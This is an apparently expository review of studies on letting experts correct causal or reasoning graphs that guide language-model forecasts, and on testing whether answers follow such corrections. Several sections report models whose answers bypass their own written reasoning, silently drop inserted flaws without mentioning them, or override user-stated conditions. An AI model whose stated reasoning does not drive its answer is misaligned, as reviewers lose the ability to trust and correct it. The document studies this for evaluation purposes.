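After the reviewer corrects the graph, the system has to use the correction. In EGO-Prompt, the edited sentence replaces the old one in the graph model's prompt. Researchers have developed other ways to apply corrections, mostly for graphs that did not come from an expert.

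*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) lets people correct a graph of the model's own reasoning. The model solves a problem in numbered steps, and a program draws each step as a node with an arrow to the next. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning produces a single chain. A person can flag a step as wrong, prune it along with everything that follows from it, or graft on a new step. After a graft, the program collects the text of the unflagged steps leading up to that point, adds the person's step and prompts the model to continue.

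One of their examples is a math problem about a farmer who has 15 cows and 23 chickens, sells 6 cows and buys 8 chickens. The model correctly counted 98 animal legs but then added two for the farmer. A user pruned that step, which also removed the wrong total of 100. The session ended with the right answer in under 15 seconds, without further output from the model.

If a person grafts in one step and then another further along, a program that follows the published formula literally would drop the first graft from the prompt. The prose description keeps every step that nobody has flagged, but the formula keeps only steps marked "valid", and grafted steps are marked "user provided". A tool for correcting expert graphs should show the reviewer the exact text that the model will receive.

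Kim, Zhao and Ju built InteractiveKG, which also turns a model's reasoning into a graph. Users can edit its nodes and links directly and choose how much detail to show. Their corrections stay in the graph when the model writes its next paragraph. Changing items one at a time can become tedious in a large graph. *Natural Language Interaction for Editing Visual Knowledge Graphs* (2025) compares clicking with two ways of typing changes in ordinary language. Typing may be convenient, but a program has to interpret the instruction, so the reviewer should check the edit before approving it.

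*CausalChat* (Zhang, Kota and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the work of an epidemiologist, because its graphs are causal. An analyst or a data-analysis algorithm drafts the graph, and GPT-4 acts as an adviser. In an example using data on cars, the algorithm found that an engine's number of cylinders and its displacement (the volume its pistons sweep) were related, but could not determine the direction. CausalChat had GPT-4 rate ten versions of the claim on a scale from 1 to 4, including "higher A causes higher B" and the reverse. It asked for each rating ten times and kept the most frequent one. The ratings favoured cylinders as the cause, and the user read GPT-4's justification before drawing the arrow from cylinders to displacement.

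In this system, a person makes the final decision and puts the correction in the causal graph rather than in instructions for a forecasting model. The disadvantage is that the reviewer's second opinion comes from a language model. If a health department used the same model to review its graph and to forecast admissions, the review and the forecast could contain the same error, and the reviewer might take their agreement as confirmation. Ten matching ratings show that GPT-4 answers consistently, which is weaker evidence than a study of engines.

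*No Black Boxes* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts which diseases a hospital patient will have at the next admission. Language models build a causal graph for each patient from hospital records and Wikipedia text. A program scores how well the graph fits the records, and a language model then revises the graph based on the score. A clinician can add a comment for the model that makes the final prediction. In the paper's example, a clinician asks that model to concentrate on kidney disease, and kidney-related diagnoses move up the list of predictions.

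That comment comes after the graph is finished, affects only one patient, and expresses an interest without correcting any arrow. A clinician who wants to change later predictions too can replace the Wikipedia text with better sources, which is closer to editing a shared graph. Han and colleagues left the comment empty when they measured accuracy, and demonstrated it on one randomly chosen patient. They also say that predictions with and without it cannot be compared directly. Their scores therefore provide no evidence that clinicians' input improves the predictions.

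*DocCHA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to link a patient's symptoms and history to a diagnosis in a graph. If confidence in the graph is low, the program picks the weakest arrow, typically one that medical databases don't support, and asks the patient a question about it, such as which symptom came first. This would suit the Vermont backlog, where a question about the sudden rise in cases could have prompted someone at the state laboratory to explain it.

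The evidence for DocCHA comes from simulated patients. A language model answered questions using transcripts of real consultations, 100 in one dataset and 120 in another, and replied "I didn't notice that" when a transcript contained no answer. DocCHA's diagnoses were up to 5.18% more accurate than GPT-4o's when both asked the same number of questions. Unlike real patients, the simulated ones mostly could not misremember or misunderstand.

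### Letting the human graph overrule the model

A language model may not follow a corrected prompt. Basu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting large language models with psychologically grounded models of causal reasoning*, avoid this problem by keeping the human graph outside the prompt and using a program to resolve conflicts. The task is to assemble or repair seven objects, including lamps, a bicycle and a toilet, in as few steps as possible. The graph's nodes are parts, and its arrows are causal links between them. The language model proposes an action, such as inspecting the connection between two parts, and the program checks whether the graph contains that connection.

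If it does, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the program compares probabilities. Connections in the human graph start with a probability of 0.9 and all others with 0.1. When the model proposes a connection outside the graph, the program averages 0.1 with its confidence in the model, which is 0.7 for two of the three models tested. For those two, the average is 0.4, so the program chooses a connection from the graph instead.

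Basu and colleagues write that the program can still choose the model's suggestion if the model repeats it often enough. That seems impossible with these settings. If the program averages again at each repetition, the value rises from 0.4 to 0.55 to 0.625 and approaches 0.7, so it never reaches 0.9. The program chooses the model's suggestion only when no untried connection from the graph remains. For GPT-4o, the third model, the program calculated confidence from the probabilities of the words in the model's answer, so the limit could be higher.

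Adding the human graph improved the average reward, which was larger when the planner needed fewer steps, for every model:

| Model | Assembly | Troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 305% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 32% | 12% |
| o3-mini | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Some of this improvement may not come from causal knowledge. GPT-4o often repeated steps, and the program blocks repeated steps whatever the graph contains. A fairer comparison would give the model the same record of past steps without the graph. The wall lamp results are better evidence that the graph itself helps. o3-mini assumed that the lamp body contained a socket for the bulb, although the prompt described a simpler lamp without one. With the human graph, o3-mini's reward rose from 56.7% to 90% of the maximum.

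The experiment had no participants. The research team drew the graphs from expert knowledge found on the internet and discussion among themselves, then tested them in simulation. The team also used manuals to help decide which assemblies and faults counted as correct. This may have made the graphs match the answers more closely than they would in a real workshop. The rule that enforces a correct graph would enforce a mistaken one just as firmly, so such a system needs more careful review than one that only advises a model.

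### What happened when people did the checking

The most detailed experiments with people used graphs of a model's written reasoning, not expert graphs that guide forecasts. They show how well people find mistakes in a diagram, which is part of what an epidemiologist has to do.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, analysed results from 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each student judged ten solutions to school mathematics problems and, if a solution seemed wrong, identified the faulty step. The researchers randomly assigned each student to plain text or to one of three interactive formats: text, code-like lines or a graph. These were the averages:

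| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty steps located | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats beat plain text on verdicts and on locating errors, but the differences in verdicts among the three were not statistically significant. The improvement may therefore come less from the graph than from features all three shared, such as a summary of the problem and matching colours for each quantity. None of the pairwise differences in time was significant. The paper prints the same overall test result, to two decimal places, for verdicts, error location and time. That is very unlikely for three different measures, so at least some of these values are probably misprints.

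A larger problem is that nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90% on the verdicts, better than any group's average. The location scores are more informative, because a student can't find the faulty step by rejecting everything. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment could not measure well how often a graph makes people see mistakes that aren't there. A reviewer who often saw such mistakes would damage the Covid graph, where most statements may be sound.

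Pather and colleagues measured the final answers instead. They recruited 24 people with backgrounds in computing or related fields and randomly assigned them to Vis-CoT or a control group. One comparison was with the model's answers without any written steps. In the other, users saw the steps but could only accept the answer or ask for a completely new one. These are the percentages of correct answers:

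| Task | No steps | Steps without editing | Vis-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 51.4 | 74.8 | 91.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions needing several steps | 63.2 | 79.5 | 94.1 |
| Planning, such as conference schedules | 45.0 | 68.0 | 92.0 |

Vis-CoT users averaged 285 seconds and 2.1 corrections per task, while people who had to regenerate whole solutions averaged 411 seconds. Vis-CoT users were slower when the model's first answer was already right. The gains in accuracy are large, but they reflect the combined work of a person and a model. The users were computing students who can do school mathematics themselves, and nothing stopped them from adding the answer to the graph. Comparison with a group that solved the problems without the model would show how much the model contributed. The graph's contribution could be measured against a group that typed corrections under ordinary text.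 The model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, is also far weaker than current ones, which make fewer of the simple mistakes that users corrected here.

Users' opinions were even more favourable. They rated their trust at 4.6 out of 5 with Vis-CoT and 2.8 with the uneditable steps, and usability at 88.2 and 65.5 out of 100. Kim and colleagues report that users were significantly better at finding and refining faulty reasoning with InteractiveKG than with plain text, and felt more confident and in control. Ratings like these may affect whether a hospital adopts a system, but people can feel in control of a forecast that is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also ran user studies of CausalChat with experts and laypeople, but the car example follows an illustrative analyst and shows only what the tool can do.

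### When a tidy graph makes people less careful

The high trust in Vis-CoT would be a good sign if users trusted it less when its answer was wrong, but Pather and colleagues report only a single average for right and wrong answers. They warn that a user could steer the model towards a mistaken answer the user already believed. People who have helped write the reasoning may find it harder to doubt.

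In *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) observed people trusting wrong answers from LinkQ, a tool that uses a language model to turn a question into a database query and draws the query as a small graph. Fourteen practitioners used it while thinking aloud, and eight rated themselves as highly experienced with graphs of this kind. The researchers warned everyone beforehand that LinkQ would make mistakes, demonstrated an unexpected result and put warning icons beside text from the model. They deliberately included questions that LinkQ tended to get wrong.

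Participants still often accepted the wrong answers. When LinkQ named *Gladiator* as the best picture of 2023, one person remembered that the film was old but suggested that a recent sequel might explain the answer. When LinkQ wrongly found no security vulnerabilities in Google Chrome, another reasoned that such a well-supported browser probably had none. The experts inspected the query graph carefully, but if the graph matched what they expected, they tended to believe the answer. Before running the query, one was certain the answer would be right. Four of the fourteen accepted answers without checking further.

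This is a serious warning for expert graphs, because an epidemiologist will usually find an expert graph familiar and sensible. The forecast can still be wrong, and checking the graph does not check the forecast. Li, Appleby and colleagues blame the diagrams, but their study had no group without them, so their evidence is what participants said and did. People also accept wrong answers from plain text. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, students with plain text missed more errors than those with graphs, but they had been told to look for errors, whereas LinkQ's users mainly wanted answers.

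The difference in instructions suggests asking an epidemiologist which statement in the graph is most likely to fail for Vermont this week, and why, rather than whether the graph looks right. The reviewer could also write down a forecast and the main reasons for it before seeing the model's. Li, Appleby and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), which found that "cognitive forcing", such as making people decide before they see a program's advice, can reduce overreliance. The experiment did not involve causal graphs, so a health department would need to try the method on its own staff.

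Links to sources let a sceptical reviewer check more than the drawing. Seven of LinkQ's users followed links to verify answers, and participants were less confident when they couldn't. An expert graph could cite a source beside each arrow, though few published graphs do. Li, Appleby and colleagues also suggest showing contradictory or alternative interpretations and marking uncertainty more prominently, but they have not tested either idea. If the experts drew alternative graphs for a disputed arrow, the reviewer could see each graph and its forecast.

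Alternatives can also mislead if a language model argues for them. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 how a higher share of people in poor health could cause higher life expectancy. It called the idea counterintuitive but still suggested factors, such as better access to healthcare, that might bring it about. A model asked to defend a reversed arrow will probably produce a fluent defence, so an alternative needs evidence as much as the original does.

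A department can measure how carefully its reviewers read by giving each one a copy of the graph with ten sound statements and ten that contain planted faults, such as reversed arrows and wrong explanations. Two reviewers might each mark eight of the faulty statements, but one might also mark one sound statement and the other seven. The second reviewer would have removed most of what the experts got right.

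## Testing whether the answer follows a correction

A reviewer who corrects an expert graph expects the forecasts to change with it. Agreement between the answer and the original graph does not show that they will. The predictor could reach "moderate increasing" for Vermont just by carrying last week's rise forward, regardless of the guidance about reported cases. Guidance and answer would then agree in every week when cases and hospitalisations were both rising, although neither affected the other. Epidemiologists call it confounding when two things go together because they share a cause, which here is the case description.

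We can test whether the answer follows a correction by changing the guidance, keeping the description the same, and checking whether the answer changes. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) ran such experiments on structures simpler than causal graphs, which made the results easier to score.

### Editing the structure while the case stays the same

The test uses tasks in which a model first fills in an intermediate structure, such as a checklist, and then gives an answer that follows from it by a fixed rule. In one task, the model grades a chemistry student by marking each of six to eight rubric items True or False. The grade is the number of items marked True, so any change to the completed rubric determines exactly what the new grade should be.

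The model reads a student's answer and writes a rubric and a grade. A program then edits the rubric in the model's reply, as though the model had written it that way, and the model writes a new grade after it. The student's answer stays in the prompt throughout. In one published example, a student explained why removing a fifth electron from a silicon atom takes far more energy than removing the fourth. The model marked seven rubric items True and gave a grade of 7. After the program changed one item to False, the model gave a grade of 6, which matched the edited rubric.

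If the model's rubric was right, the program introduces an error. If it was wrong, the program replaces it with the correct one. Two scores summarise the results. Let m be the structure the model wrote and y its answer, let m* be the edited structure and y* the new answer, and let C(m) be the answer that the fixed rule gives for m. Then:

F_ID = the share of cases where y = C(m)

F_Strong = the share of cases where y = C(m) and y* = C(m*)

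F_ID ("in-distribution") measures agreement before anyone interferes. F_Strong also requires the answer to follow the edit. Suppose a model grades five students on an invented four-item rubric about how vaccines reduce hospital admissions:

| Student | Items marked True | Grade | Items True after the edit | New grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
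| D | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first grade matches the rubric for everyone except D, so F_ID is 4/5, or 0.8. Both grades match only for A and C, so F_Strong is 2/5, or 0.4. The gap of 0.4 comes from B and E, whose grades matched the rubric until someone changed it.

### Results from twelve models

Somov and colleagues tested twelve open models, with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. Besides 1,233 chemistry answers, these contained 178 claims to check with yes-or-no questions, 1,252 statements about tables to check with a query, and 788 short computer programs. For each program, the model recorded the value of every variable line by line and then gave the output. Averaging the printed scores of all twelve models gives:

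| Benchmark | Agreement before the edit (F_ID) | Agreement after it | Both (F_Strong) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Statements about tables | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Computer programs | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The paper reports an average gap of around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks, which matches the printed scores when the largest model is left out. The smaller gap for tables doesn't show that the models did better there, because their answers seldom agreed with their own queries to begin with and agreement had little room to fall.

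Larger models did better at grading, where the three largest had gaps of 6 to 13 points. On computer programs, larger models could do worse. The largest, a version of Qwen 3, gave answers matching its own record of the variables in 74% of cases before the edit and 17% afterwards. The program was still in the prompt, so a capable model could work out the output from it without using the record. Expert graphs may have the same problem, because the description of Vermont also stays in the prompt and a better forecaster needs the guidance less.

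The models also followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that repaired them, which is the opposite of what a reviewer wants. Some of this difference may arise because only cases the model got wrong can receive a repair, and those cases are probably harder. A repair may also change more of the structure. In the published grading examples, the repair changed two items and the introduced error changed one.

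### Miscounting or bypass

A grade can fail to follow the rubric because the model ignored the rubric or because it used the rubric but miscounted. In another published example, the model seems to have miscounted. It marked four items True and gave a grade of 6. The paper says 6 is the correct score for this rubric, but under the stated rule the score should be 4. After the program supplied the correct rubric, with two items True, the model gave a grade of 2.

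Miscounting alone could produce a gap as large as the ones in the table. If a model always used the rubric but counted correctly only 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, its F_ID would be 0.70 and its F_Strong would be 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, a gap of 21 points.

Comparing agreement before and after the edit helps separate the two explanations, since changing one item shouldn't make counting much harder. For grading, average agreement fell only from 0.63 to 0.58, so miscounting could explain most of the disagreement. For computer programs it fell from 0.46 to 0.30, and for the largest model from 0.74 to 0.17. Bypass is the more likely explanation there, because changing one value in the record hardly makes the last step harder. For fact-checking, agreement fell from 0.70 to 0.55, probably for both reasons.

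Some failures may be neither. One small Llama model had an accuracy of 0.00 on the true-or-false statements about tables, where guessing would have got about half right. It probably wrote answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Such failures lower F_ID and F_Strong but aren't evidence of how the model reasons.

### Three attempts to close the gap

Somov and colleagues first had a tool, a small program, do the final calculation instead of the model. The model copied its checklist into a request to the tool, which returned the answer. With eight models, this reduced most of the gaps to below 0.03. The exceptions included two small models, which still had gaps of 0.26 and 0.18 on grading because they had trouble writing the request correctly.

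The paper concludes that failed calculation caused much of the original gap. But a tool prevents both miscounting and bypass, because a model that would have ignored the checklist no longer chooses the answer. The improvement therefore can't show how much each contributed, and the paper itself attributes the gap on computer programs to bypass. The tool works well for making answers follow corrections, and systems that compute their answers from a graph take the same idea further. However, it can reduce accuracy, which fell on average from 0.49 to 0.28 on tables and from 0.40 to 0.30 on programs, but hardly changed on grading. When the model's structure is worse than its direct judgement, an answer that follows the structure repeats the structure's mistakes.

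Stronger instructions are easier to try. The standard prompt doesn't mention edits, so a model might reasonably treat a rubric that contradicts the student's answer as a mistake. One alternative prompt included a warning that someone might have altered the structure and an instruction to prioritize it. Another called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". With the most forceful wording, the F_Strong of Qwen-3 8B, a fairly small model, rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on grading but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking. The paper describes the benefits of prompting as limited, though they were larger for some bigger models. Qwen-3 32B, for example, rose from 0.50 to 0.76 on fact-checking. A health department could sensibly tell its model that an expert has reviewed the graph, then check whether this makes any difference.

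The third attempt was preference training, which adjusts a model's weights so that it favours one of two possible replies. The preferred reply followed the edit, and the other kept the original answer. On grading, this raised the F_Strong of Qwen-3 8B from 0.52 to 0.73. On fact-checking, the same model's accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 and its F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93, but its F_Strong fell from 0.31 to 0.29. Its fact-checking answers were more often correct and agreed more often with its checklists, but they followed edits no more often than before, which accuracy and agreement alone would not have shown.

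### Newer models and other kinds of edit

All twelve models are open, because the experiment requires control over the model's own reply, and most are small by current standards. The researchers turned off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, in which it writes out long reasoning before answering. Other experiments test reasoning models and commercial models, but those experiments change free-form reasoning, for which no fixed rule determines the right answer.

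In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted plausible but flawed arguments at the start of the reasoning of twelve open reasoning models. By their definition, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Most of these were unfaithful because the output was inconsistent, for example when the reasoning supported one answer and the model gave another without explanation. Some models dropped the flaw and gave the right answer without mentioning the change. Such a silent correction is a problem for a hospital that keeps its guidance for later review, even when the forecast is right, because the forecast wasn't based on the saved text. Model size didn't reliably predict faithfulness here either. Faithfulness rose from 42% to 73% between two sizes of Qwen 3 but fell from 32% to 28% between two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

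The definition lets a model depart from the inserted argument if it points out the flaw. However, the formula also requires the reasoning or the answer to differ from the original. A model that pointed out the flaw and then returned to its original reasoning and answer would therefore fail, even though a hospital would want it to do this when a reviewer makes a mistake.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of sixteen models, including commercial ones. With a version of Claude Opus, a deletion changed the answer to a medical question less than 2% of the time. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 74–88% of deletions on five of six tasks. An answer that stays the same after a deletion may still depend on the reasoning as a whole. DeepSeek-V3.2 was 55 percentage points more accurate at school mathematics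 when it wrote out its steps, but deleting a single step changed its answer only about 4% of the time. The other steps presumably made up for the missing one. A graph with thirteen arrows could have the same redundancy, so a test that deletes only one arrow could miss the graph's influence on the answer.

The type of edit also matters. In the deletion experiment, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer after 91% of deletions in school mathematics. What appears to be the same model was faithful in only 33% of the mathematics problems with inserted flaws. A model can depend on its own steps and still reject, or silently ignore, a false one. Reviewers therefore need different tests for deleting arrows and adding them.

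### When the graph contradicts what the model learned

An expert graph is most useful where it contains something the model would not have predicted. Suppose one state tests mainly hospital patients. More admissions there lead to more reported cases, so the expert reverses the usual arrow from cases to admissions. The model was probably trained on thousands of texts in which cases lead to admissions, so the reversed arrow is also the one its answer is most likely not to reflect.

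In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking a causal claim and then asked a yes-or-no question. The models answered at least 90% of questions correctly when the claim agreed with common knowledge (for example, heavy rain causes flooding). Accuracy fell to between 60% and 75% when the claim added something new (for example, rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables), and to close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing, when the claim contradicted common knowledge.

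The last result may exaggerate the problem. In one question, the model had to assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand and then say whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth. The expected answer was yes. But the assumption doesn't cancel the other effects of rain, and one version of the prompt invited the model to "extrapolate beyond the given context", so a "no" is defensible. An expert can avoid this ambiguity by stating what an unusual arrow replaces as well as what it adds.

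Models tend to do worse with reversed arrows even when they only have to read the graph. When Sheth and colleagues reversed the arrows in their insurance and patient-monitoring graphs, most scores for identifying causes and effects fell. GPT-4's F1 for direct causes in the insurance graph was 0.58, compared with 0.75 for the baseline graph, though its score for direct effects rose. One of the printed F1 scores is −0.01, which is impossible, so the exact figures may be unreliable. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that reasoning models override unusual conditions set by the user and return to familiar patterns, so we can't assume that turning on Qwen 3's reasoning mode would have closed its gaps.

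Models can follow a stated graph closely when nothing in it seems wrong. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models short stories in which two independent causes could produce one effect. They then asked for probabilities. Most models kept to the stated links more strictly than 48 students who answered the same questions. The students allowed more for causes that the stories didn't mention. A smaller study with the same kind of graph, *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), had found that knowledge of the subject affected models more than people. In the 2026 study, however, no model's answers differed significantly between stories about weather, the economy and society.

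Such strictness can make forecasts worse. If the Covid graph leaves out a new variant, a model that treats the listed causes as complete may assign too high a probability to high immunity keeping admissions down.

Training a model to follow premises can also make it use irrelevant ones. In another experiment, Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial set of facts, then trained them again to accept altered ones. The models learned to repeat whatever the altered fact mentioned, even when it had nothing to do with the question. A forecasting model trained to follow corrections should therefore also be given corrections that should not change its answer.

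### Testing an expert graph

With a rubric, the researchers knew which grade each edit implied. A causal graph rarely allows this, because an arrow doesn't show how strong an effect is. Suppose admissions have a 10% chance of rising for reasons outside the graph, and a surge in cases is enough to cause a rise 80% of the time. Dettki and colleagues combine such causes with a formula that, for one active cause, gives a probability of 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 that admissions rise. If a surge is enough only 20% of the time, the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The same arrow therefore supports a forecast of rising admissions only in the first case.

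Deleting the arrow lowers both probabilities to 0.10. The forecast changes from a rise to no rise in the first case but stays the same in the second, even though the model followed the edit perfectly in both. The test should therefore measure how often the model gives each label over repeated runs. Before the runs, the expert writes down which way each edit should shift the forecast. A false edit is as useful as a true one, because the test checks whether the answer follows the graph, not whether the forecast is right.

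EGO-Prompt removes one obstacle to the test, because testers can edit its expert graph. Han and colleagues had difficulty testing commercial models because providers often prevent outsiders from editing a model's own reasoning. EGO-Prompt's two stages also let testers measure separately whether the guidance changes and whether the label does.

For Vermont, the obvious relevant arrow runs from reported cases to hospitalisations. If the expert deletes it, the model should give "moderate increasing" less often. The deletion may have no effect, however, because a language model can fill the gap from its training. A second version should therefore state that "reported cases do not affect hospitalisations." If only this denial changes the forecast, the model responds to what the expert writes but fills in what the expert leaves out, and a reviewer who wants to remove a relation has to deny it explicitly.

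The arrow from demographics to vaccination is a good choice for the irrelevant deletion, because the Vermont description contains no ages and its vaccination figures are already known. Removing the arrow should change the forecast no more than rerunning the same prompt does. A larger change would mean that the forecast is sensitive to the prompt's length or wording, and deleting a relevant arrow would then have to change the forecast by even more to count as evidence.

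Reversing an arrow, as Zhao and colleagues did in some runs of EGO-Prompt, makes the graph contradict what the model learned in training. If the graph now shows hospitalisations driving reported cases, the recent jump in cases is no longer a reason to expect more admissions, and the forecast should move down as it did after the denial. If the guidance still cites rising cases as the reason, the graph model is using what it learned elsewhere. If the guidance drops that reason but the forecast doesn't change, the predictor isn't using the guidance.

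Finally, the expert can replace the whole graph with an unrelated one of the same length, such as the graph about road crashes. This also deals with redundancy, since no relevant arrows remain to make up for a missing one. If the forecasts are just as accurate as before, the benefit of the original graph came from the extra text or the extra step. The results for Vermont might look like this, with invented counts from 20 runs of each version:

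| Version of the graph | Guidance cites rising cases | Forecast is "moderate increasing" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19 | 14 |
| Irrelevant arrow deleted | 19 | 13 |
| Relevant arrow deleted | 17 | 13 |
| Relevant arrow denied | 2 | 6 |
| Relevant arrow reversed | 11 | 10 |
| Road-crash graph | 16 | 12 |

Here the model's answer follows a denial of the arrow. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as 14 against 6 less than 3% of the time. But deleting the arrow has almost no effect, and most of the guidance still appears even when the graph is about road crashes. The model could evidently link cases to admissions without the graph. An expert reading the original guidance would have recognised the arrow and credited the graph with it.

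A department would need to repeat this for many states, since one state can't show how often forecasts follow the graph. Someone also has to judge hundreds of guidance texts that have no single correct wording. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The researchers used a language model to turn each answer into a small causal graph, checked whether the text supported each arrow, and scored the answer against a rubric written for that question. Among the weak answers from each of six recent models, the share that drifted from the premise ranged from 14.5% (GPT-5.5) to 38.8%. The judge was GPT-5.4, which could favour a model from the same company, but its overall scores correlated well with human scores (0.83). A department could convert its guidance into arrows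 in the same way and list every arrow that is absent from the edited graph.

The choice of cases affects what the test can detect. When Basu and Chakraborty used invented reviews with a single clue about the writer's opinion, deleting a step of Claude's reasoning changed its answer 3% of the time. This rose to 35% when the clues conflicted, as in a review of a film with terrible acting but a beautiful story. Vermont is a fairly good case because rising immunity and rising infections point in opposite directions. It would be better if hospitalisations had fallen slightly in the latest week, because a model that assumed the latest change would continue would then give a different answer from one that followed the arrow from cases to admissions.

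## Letting a program edit the graph from its errors

EGO-Prompt's optimiser, the program that revises the graph, starts only from a wrong forecast, whereas a human reviewer usually knows something about the subject that the graph gets wrong. The optimiser uses a language model to guess which words caused the error and rewrite them, then keeps the new version if it scores better on a set of other cases.

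### From a wrong forecast to an edit

The method borrows an idea from neural network training, in which a program adjusts the network's weights using a gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change to each weight would affect the error. A prompt is text, so it has no such numbers. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) instead uses written criticism from a language model, which it calls a textual gradient and describes as a metaphor. The system shows a model an exchange and the criticisms of its result, and asks how to improve an earlier part, such as the prompt. It then asks for a new version that incorporates the advice. In one example, a short prompt for reasoning questions grew into a longer one with instructions to list every item and check the total, and accuracy rose from 77.8% to 91.9%.

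Zhao and colleagues apply this to three texts: the predictor's instructions, the graph model's instructions and the expert graph. If Vermont is one of the training cases, a step might go like this:

1. The graph model writes guidance for Vermont, and the predictor answers "stable".
2. A program compares the answer with the correct label, "moderate increasing", and produces a sentence such as "Prediction does not match."
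3. GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one making the forecasts, criticises the answer, then the guidance, then the three texts. It might write that the graph should explain how soon admissions follow a rise in cases.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the predictor's instructions. The system forecasts all 100 validation cases with the new version and keeps it only if F1 rises.
5. GPT-4o rewrites the graph and the graph model's instructions, and the system tests these two together in the same way.

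Each run has 6 to 12 steps and each step uses three training cases, so the critic receives at most 36 cases, while the Covid dataset contains 5,200.

The program updates the prompt and the graph in turn, keeping one fixed while it tests a change to the other, because changing both at once can produce what Zhao and colleagues call "conflicting update signals". To correct the Vermont forecast, for example, GPT-4o might strengthen the graph's statement about rising cases and also tell the predictor to give more weight to recent trends. Either change might be enough, but together they could push the forecast to "substantial increasing". If the program tested them together and F1 fell, it would discard both.

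However, the fifth step still combines changes to two texts. If the graph has a new arrow and the graph model's instructions have a new request for shorter guidance, either change could be responsible for a higher score. One revision of the graph can also contain several edits, so some of the edits that survive may not have improved the score. The algorithm as printed also produces all the criticism before the first rewrite, so GPT-4o could revise the graph to fix an error that the predictor's new instructions have already fixed. The description of costs includes two rounds of forecasting and criticism per step, so the actual program may produce new criticism between rewrites.

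### What the program may change

GPT-4o has to follow written rules when it edits the Covid graph. It may add a relation between two of the eight blocks in the case description if the input clearly supports it. It may modify a relation by pointing the arrow at a different effect or rewriting the explanation. It may delete a relation that is unsupported or that "may negatively impact model inference".

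These rules keep the graph readable, since every node still matches a block that an epidemiologist can look up. They also prevent the program from finding a cause that the descriptions leave out, such as a new variant. An epidemiologist would delete an arrow for being false, but the deletion rule also lets the program delete a true one if the forecasts are better without it. Zhao and colleagues define the graph as acyclic, but none of the rules covers cycles, so someone has to check for them after each run.

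A step costs between $0.31 and $0.40, and a full run costs about $2 to $5. Forecasts account for little of this. With GPT-4o mini, 100 Covid forecasts cost about four cents, so testing two candidates on the validation set costs about eight cents.

### Scores on three tasks

The Covid task has five labels. The crash task has four levels of severity, from "no apparent injury" to "fatal", and the Swiss travel task has three options, a choice between car, train and the Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed line. Zhao and colleagues describe their samples as balanced, so random guessing would be right about 20%, 25% and 33% of the time, respectively.

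They compared EGO-Prompt with the original prompt, which contains the case description and basic instructions, and with five other methods. Zero-Shot-CoT asks the model to reason step by step. Auto-CoT adds worked examples that a model has written, and PHP gives the model its earlier answers as hints. ProTeGi and TextGrad both revise the prompt with textual gradients but have no graph. These are the mean F1 scores across the three tasks:

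| Method | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.328 | 0.394 | 0.362 |
| Zero-Shot-CoT | 0.339 | 0.426 | 0.375 |
| Auto-CoT | 0.345 | 0.348 | 0.386 |
| PHP | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.356 |
| ProTeGi | 0.382 | 0.435 | 0.378 |
| TextGrad | 0.345 | 0.428 | 0.377 |
| EGO-Prompt | 0.410 | 0.491 | 0.421 |

EGO-Prompt has the highest mean with all three models, 7% to 13% above the next best method. Once optimised, EGO-Prompt with GPT-4o mini costs less than a hundredth as much per forecast as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 without a graph, which had a mean F1 of 0.375. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so the scores don't show how much a graph would help a current one. The table's Auto-CoT row also looks unreliable. Its Covid scores are identical for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, as are its travel scores, which suggests a copying mistake.

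The advantage looks smaller when measured by the number of correct answers. With GPT-4o mini, EGO-Prompt got 122 of 285 answers right and ProTeGi got 119, and ProTeGi did better on travel. With each of the other models, EGO-Prompt got ten more right than its closest rival.

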